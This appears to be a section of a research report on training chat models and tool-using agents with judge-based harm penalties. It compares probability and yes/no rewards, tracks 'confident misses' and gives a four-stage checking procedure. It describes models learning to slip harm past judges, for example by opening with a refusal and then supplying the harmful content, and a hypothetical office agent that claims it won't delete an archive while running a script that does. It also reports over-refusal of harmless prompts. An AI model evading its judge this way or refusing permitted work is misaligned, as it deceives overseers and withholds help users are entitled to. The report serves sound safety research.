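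## Training with the penalty and checking the result

The calculations so far cover one group of attempts at a time. A real training run has thousands of groups, and the agent adapts to the judge as it learns, so small errors in the scores can add up. In the closest test of this, Lee and colleagues trained the same chat model on a judge's probability and on yes/no verdicts, and tracked which kinds of harmful response remained.

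### The training runs

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. At each step, each model wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts. The prompts came from a pool of 12,000, of which 40% were harmful requests, 30% were borderline requests and 30% were ordinary instructions. On a harmful prompt, the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability that the response was harmful. On all other prompts, it was 1 minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal, so a model lost reward if it refused everything.

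A reward of 1 − p is the same as a task reward of 1 with a penalty of p at λ = 1. Every response to a harmful prompt gets the same task reward, so the total rewards differ only because of risk. This is simpler than the office agent's situation, because no response could earn extra reward by being harmful, whereas the office agent can finish its task by deleting the archive. The responses also contained no tool calls.

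Three variants changed how the judge scored responses to harmful prompts:

- The cut used Jev's probability but gave a reward of 1 below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
- The verdict came from gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, which answered the same question with yes or no.
- WildGuard's probability replaced Jev's, for refusals as well as for harm.

Lee and colleagues ran each variant twice with different random seeds. They tested the cut and WildGuard only on Llama.

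### How many groups carried a signal

These are the shares of zero-signal groups for harmful prompts on Llama, and the spread of rewards in the other groups:

| Reward | Groups with no signal | Standard deviation in the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 70–75% | 0.06 |
| Jev's probability, cut at 0.5 | 92% | about 0.41 |
| gpt-4o-mini's verdict | 87–88% | about 0.41 |

About 13 of the 32 prompts in each step were harmful, so the model learned from roughly one harmful prompt per step with the cut and three or four with the probability.

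On Llama, even the probability left most groups tied. Llama already refused most of the harmful requests before training, and Jev gives probabilities to only two decimal places, so the eight refusals in a group probably often got identical scores. Qwen had fewer such ties, and the probability left 40% of its groups without a signal, compared with 85–86% for the verdict.

Lee and colleagues describe the signal from yes/no rewards as sparse and oversized. The sparseness matters more because their training normalizes the advantages. A group in which Jev's probabilities differ by a few hundredths therefore moves the model about as far as one with a clear yes and a clear no, so the probability reward depends on those small differences reflecting real differences in harm.

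### Harm, refusals and helpfulness

HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful content, shows how often the trained Llama still complied. Before training, it complied with 28.7% of them. Each cell gives the two runs:

| Reward | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 16.3%, 3.3% | 3.7%, 1.3% | 4.0%, 15.3% |
| Jev's probability, cut at 0.5 | 30.7%, 18.3% | 23.0%, 7.0% | 16.3%, 16.7% |
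| gpt-4o-mini's verdict | 4.0%, 73.0% | 27.3%, 1.7% | 6.0%, 7.7% |
| WildGuard's probability | 38.3%, 14.0% | 14.0%, 9.7% | 4.0%, 6.3% |

At the final step, the verdict was not clearly worse than the probability. Its two runs averaged about 7%, compared with about 10% for the probability. The cut gives a cleaner comparison because it uses the same judge as the probability. It was clearly worse than the probability in only one of the two runs.

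The final step is a poor basis for choosing a reward, however, because results from the same run could swing by tens of points between checkpoints. Averaged over all six results, success was 7% for the probability, 19% for the cut and 20% for the verdict. The probability's lead over the verdict depends largely on one checkpoint at 73.0%, without which the verdict's average falls to 9%. The cut is also a yes/no reward but never had a checkpoint like that, so a yes/no reward alone doesn't explain it. Lee and colleagues suspect that gpt-4o-mini's verdicts, the random seed or both caused it.

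On StrongREJECT, another benchmark of harmful requests, Llama did score better after training on the probability than after training on the verdict. It scored 0.018 before training, 0.009 and 0.013 after training on the probability, and 0.029 and 0.027 after training on the verdict (lower is safer). These scores are all low, so the benchmark had little room to show an improvement.

Training Qwen on the probability reduced HarmBench success from 24.0% to 5.3% and 4.7%, while training on the verdict reduced it only to 17.0% and 19.7%. The larger reduction came partly from Qwen refusing more often. It refused 47.8% and 76.9% of the harmless but risky-looking prompts in OR-Bench-Hard after training on the probability, and 19.2% and 15.5% after training on the verdict, compared with 17.9% before training. For the office agent, the equivalent would be to leave the shared drive alone whenever a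 request mentions deleting something.

Llama paid for its safety in other ways. The table shows its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard after training, and how often a judge model preferred its answers to ordinary instructions over those of the original Llama:

| Reward | Harmless prompts refused | Answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.7% | 50% |
| Jev's probability | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
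| Jev's probability, cut at 0.5 | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| gpt-4o-mini's verdict | 29.7%, 31.5% | 25.3%, 33.1% |
| WildGuard's probability | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |

All four rewards made the answers worse. On ordinary instructions, these runs rewarded the model only for not refusing, and with Jev's probability its average answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 and 283. Lee and colleagues fixed this on Llama by adding Jev's expected helpfulness rating, on a five-level scale, to the reward for harmless prompts. The judge then preferred the trained model's answers 59.4% and 53.2% of the time, and HarmBench success fell to 1.7% and 3.3%. An office agent's task reward should prevent the same decline, provided it measures how well the agent did the work and not just whether it tried.

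### Confident misses during training

HarmBench counts harmful responses but doesn't show whether the judge could have caught them, so Lee and colleagues also tracked confident misses, which are harmful responses that the judge labels safe with high confidence. At Jev's threshold of 0.93, the judge gives a confident miss a probability of harm below about 0.07, so the response receives almost no penalty.

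In the offline test, Jev's confident errors were 30 misses and no false alarms, and other guards made many of the same errors. At a comparable threshold, Llama-Guard-3 missed 29 responses and WildGuard missed 33. Llama-Guard-3's misses included 15 of Jev's 30, and WildGuard's included 16, whereas independent errors would have produced an overlap of about three. Adding a second guard would therefore leave about half of Jev's confident misses undetected.

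To follow these misses during training, Lee and colleagues had a separate guard, Qwen3Guard, label all the responses. Its labels never affected the reward. They then computed two rates for harmful prompts:

- The passed-harm rate is the number of confident misses divided by all responses.
- The gate-pass rate is the number of confident misses divided by the harmful responses only.

The first Llama run with Jev's probability shows why both measures are needed. Between the first 50 steps and the second half of training, harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of all responses, and passed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. But the gate-pass rate rose from 14.3% to 18.1%, because training removed the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed. The gate-pass rate alone would have wrongly suggested that the model was learning to get harmful responses past the judge.

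Passed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability, including those with the helpfulness score and those with a different learning rate or a stronger pull towards the original model. The fall was statistically significant in seven. With the cut, passed harm rose from 2.41% to 3.93% in one run and from 2.00% to 3.74% in the other. Lee and colleagues call this escape. With gpt-4o-mini's verdict, passed harm also rose in both Llama runs, but not significantly.

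The cut may have this effect because it gives a half-answer scored at 0.4 the same reward as a plain refusal scored at 0.01. The increase was concentrated in medical and mental-health prompts, where passed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on other prompts. However, Lee and colleagues made this split after seeing the results, and the change on the health prompts was not significant under a second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b.

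The two reference judges disagreed more sharply about WildGuard. According to Qwen3Guard, passed harm stayed flat at about 0.2%. According to gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, a significant increase, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. Most of the responses behind this increase opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. HarmBench success was low at the end of both runs, so it would not have revealed the problem either.

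An office agent could similarly learn to write that it will not delete the archive and then run a script that deletes it. A judge that reads mostly the agent's text could miss this, but the simulator would still record the deletion.

### What people found in the same responses

The passed-harm figures depend on a model's labels, so two people labelled 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The two people judged only 13.3% of these 60 harmful, with a 95% interval from 5.0% to 23.3%. The reference judges had therefore overstated the number of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed by a factor of seven to nine.

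In the two audited runs, Qwen3Guard's estimate of passed harm was about 1.1% of responses late in training. The human labels suggest a true rate of around 0.1%, but that rate counts responses labelled "unsafe", and there were only 18 of those. An estimated 0.1% of the responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard passed were harmful.

Among the responses that Jev had confidently passed, people labeled ten as harmful. Three other judges scored those ten. gpt-4o-mini caught none, while GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the rest. Even strong judges may miss the same harmful responses as Jev, but the labels are doubtful. The two annotators agreed only slightly better than chance overall (a kappa of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement), and none of the ten had a "harmful" label from both.

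The audit also included 40 responses for which Jev's judgment was uncertain, and people found nine of them harmful. As a second judge, gpt-4o-mini flagged seven of the nine harmful responses but also 58% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.6 flagged eight of the harmful responses and 26% of the harmless ones. In a separate pair of Llama runs, Lee and colleagues sent uncertain responses to gpt-4o-mini during training. HarmBench success ended at 2.3% and 9.7%, but the models refused 49.7% and 39.3% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard.

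Nobody audited the runs with the cut or with WildGuard, so only model labels support the increases in passed harm in those runs. The sample also came only from the last 50 steps, so it can't confirm that passed harm fell during training.

### Evidence from other training runs

None of these runs used a three- or five-level risk rating, and no other study in this report compares such a rating directly with a probability. The other training runs provide partial evidence.

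In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-32B to rate eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a five-point scale. On safety prompts, a single rating covered both safety and helpfulness. The paper is mainly about an additional training stage before GRPO, but it also includes two models that skipped that stage. Both models improved in safety and general ability during GRPO, although the smaller one, with 1.7 billion parameters, lost some of its gains late in training. When the 4-billion-parameter model instead trained only on general prompts, with no safety rating, it ended 13.2 points less safe. The prompts changed along with the reward, so this difference can't be attributed to the ratings alone. Still, the runs suggest that training on a written five-point rating can make a chat model safer. They don't show whether a probability would have worked better.

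Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, compared several degrees of detail in the reward, for a model that rewrites search queries. One of their rewards gave credit in bands, which makes it the closest of them to a short rating scale. They first had the untrained model write eight versions of each query and scored the same versions with every reward. The middle column shows how many groups would have carried a signal, and the last column shows how often a search found the answer in its top three results after training:

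| Reward | Groups with a signal | Answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Bands | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Continuous | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Continuous, plus a checklist from experts | about 44% | 73.6–74.0% |

Without rewriting, the search found the answer 71.9% of the time, so the continuous reward only brought the model back to that level. The checklist added hardly any signal but improved the results, presumably because it measured something more useful. For an agent's penalty, this means removing ties isn't enough if the finer scores don't track harm. The comparison is imperfect because the continuous reward also depended on how faithful a rewrite was to the original question.

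In *SafeMCP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use a graded reward to train a guard that removes dangerous tools before an agent can choose them. With an all-or-nothing reward, a guard that overlooked one dangerous tool would get no more reward than one that overlooked them all. The guard is the model being trained, so the paper doesn't show how an agent responds to a penalty.

Two studies did train agents on tool calls. Agarwal and colleagues compared their pairwise judge, which picks the better of two attempts, with a judge that saw one attempt at a time. They describe the second reward as scalar, but its prompt allowed only two answers, "appropriate" and "inappropriate". The comparison is therefore between pairwise choices and a yes/no verdict. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

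| | Before training | Yes/no verdict | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on harmful tasks | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 74% | 79% | 87% |
| Followed instructions planted in tool results | 40% | 44% | 33% |
| Score on harmless tasks it attempted | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% | 10% | 15% |

The pairwise judge did better on everything except refusals of harmless tasks. Ties may explain part of its lead. If each attempt has an 80% chance of an "appropriate" verdict, all four attempts in a group get the same verdict 41% of the time. The rest of the reward covered only formatting and length, so the agent learned nothing about safety from a tied group. The pairwise judge preferred whichever attempt came first in about 60% of comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues randomized the order, which turns this bias into noise. Pairwise scores also can't show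 that all four attempts were dangerous, because the points always add up to six.

Loye and colleagues repeated their comparison of checklists and Qwen3Guard's verdict using a 14-billion-parameter agent. Average risk was 27.7% with the verdict and 24.8% with the checklists, a gap of about three points, down from about ten in the first comparison. Both agents were about equally good at ordinary tool use. A second yes/no reward, based on fixed rules about which tools the agent could call, did slightly better than the guard on both sizes of agent.

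Training GLM-4.7-Flash on either the fixed rules or the guard's verdict destroyed the agent's ability to use tools, with all three random seeds. The verdict never rewarded a finished task, but the fixed rules did require a tool call on harmless requests, so the lack of a reward for finishing tasks may not explain both failures. The training data may have contributed, since 2,000 of the 2,353 tasks were harmful and only 118 were harmless. The checklists measured different things from the guard, so the study can't separate the effect of a graded reward from that of better criteria.

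### A four-stage check for tool calls

Lee and colleagues divide their checks into four stages, which a developer can adapt for the office agent. They fixed only the threshold rule in advance and based the other criteria on the same study's results, so nobody has yet tested the whole procedure on new runs.

1. **Set the threshold before training.** Fix the wording of the judge's question, and tell the judge to assess the call itself and not what the agent says about its safety. Then find the lowest confidence at which the judge's verdicts are at least 95% accurate on labelled calls. The threshold doesn't enter the penalty. It only defines which errors count as confident misses. Lee and colleagues used 100 items, which is few. With a later version of Jev, one or two items would have moved the threshold from 0.93 to 0.86. The labelled set also needs plenty of harmful calls, because if only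 2% are harmful, a judge that passes everything is 98% accurate. *Symptom:* no threshold reaches the target, or it moves a lot when a few labels change.

2. **Look at the errors offline.** Count confident misses and confident false alarms separately, for each type of tool. For a judge that writes ratings from 1 to 5, count the harmful calls rated 1. Then add a sentence such as "the user has approved this" to harmful calls and score them again. When Lee and colleagues added similar claims to 801 harmful responses, at most 1.7% of Jev's verdicts flipped and no confident verdict did, but the notes that reversed 23% of its verdicts in pairwise judging show that this can't be taken for granted. The developer can also borrow Bansal and colleagues' method here: let the untrained agent attempt a few hundred tasks eight times each, score the attempts with every candidate judge, and count the ties.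 *Symptom:* the confident errors are all misses, they cluster at one tool, or most groups are tied.

3. **Run a trial and track passed harm.** Train the agent with the penalty for a few hundred steps, and compare passed harm in the first 50 steps with passed harm later on. The labels should come from sources that don't affect the reward. The simulator's record of deleted files and payments is the best of these, and a model from another family can serve as a second. To get a 95% interval for the change, resample whole tasks. If the interval lies entirely below zero, the judge passes this stage. If it lies entirely above zero, the developer needs another judge or another form of penalty. If it includes zero, or if the second source shows a significant increase, the decision depends on the human audit. An agent that makes fewer calls will also have less passed harm, so task completion belongs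 in the same report. *Symptom:* passed harm rises, the sources disagree, or the agent finishes fewer harmless tasks. A rising gate-pass rate alone is not a reason to stop.

4. **Have people audit the results.** Sample attempts from several groups: those that the judge passed and the reference flagged, those that both passed, and those on which the judge was unsure. Lee and colleagues' interval of 5% to 23% came from 60 responses, and halving its width would take about 240. Sampling from the start of training as well as the end would show whether the true rate changed. Two people should label each attempt with the simulator's record in front of them. *Symptom:* people find harm in attempts that both the judge and the reference passed, or they disagree so often that the definition of harm needs work first.

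The developer should use several checkpoints in stages 3 and 4, given how far HarmBench success swung within single runs.

When the judge is updated to a new version, the developer should repeat the second and third stages and confirm that the old threshold still meets its target. The offline part is cheap. When TypeSafe updated Jev from version 1.13 to 1.14, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 test items for 14 cents. The two versions agreed on at least 98% of verdicts in every dataset, and the new one still had 29 confident misses. If the developer switches to a different judge, they need to repeat all four stages.
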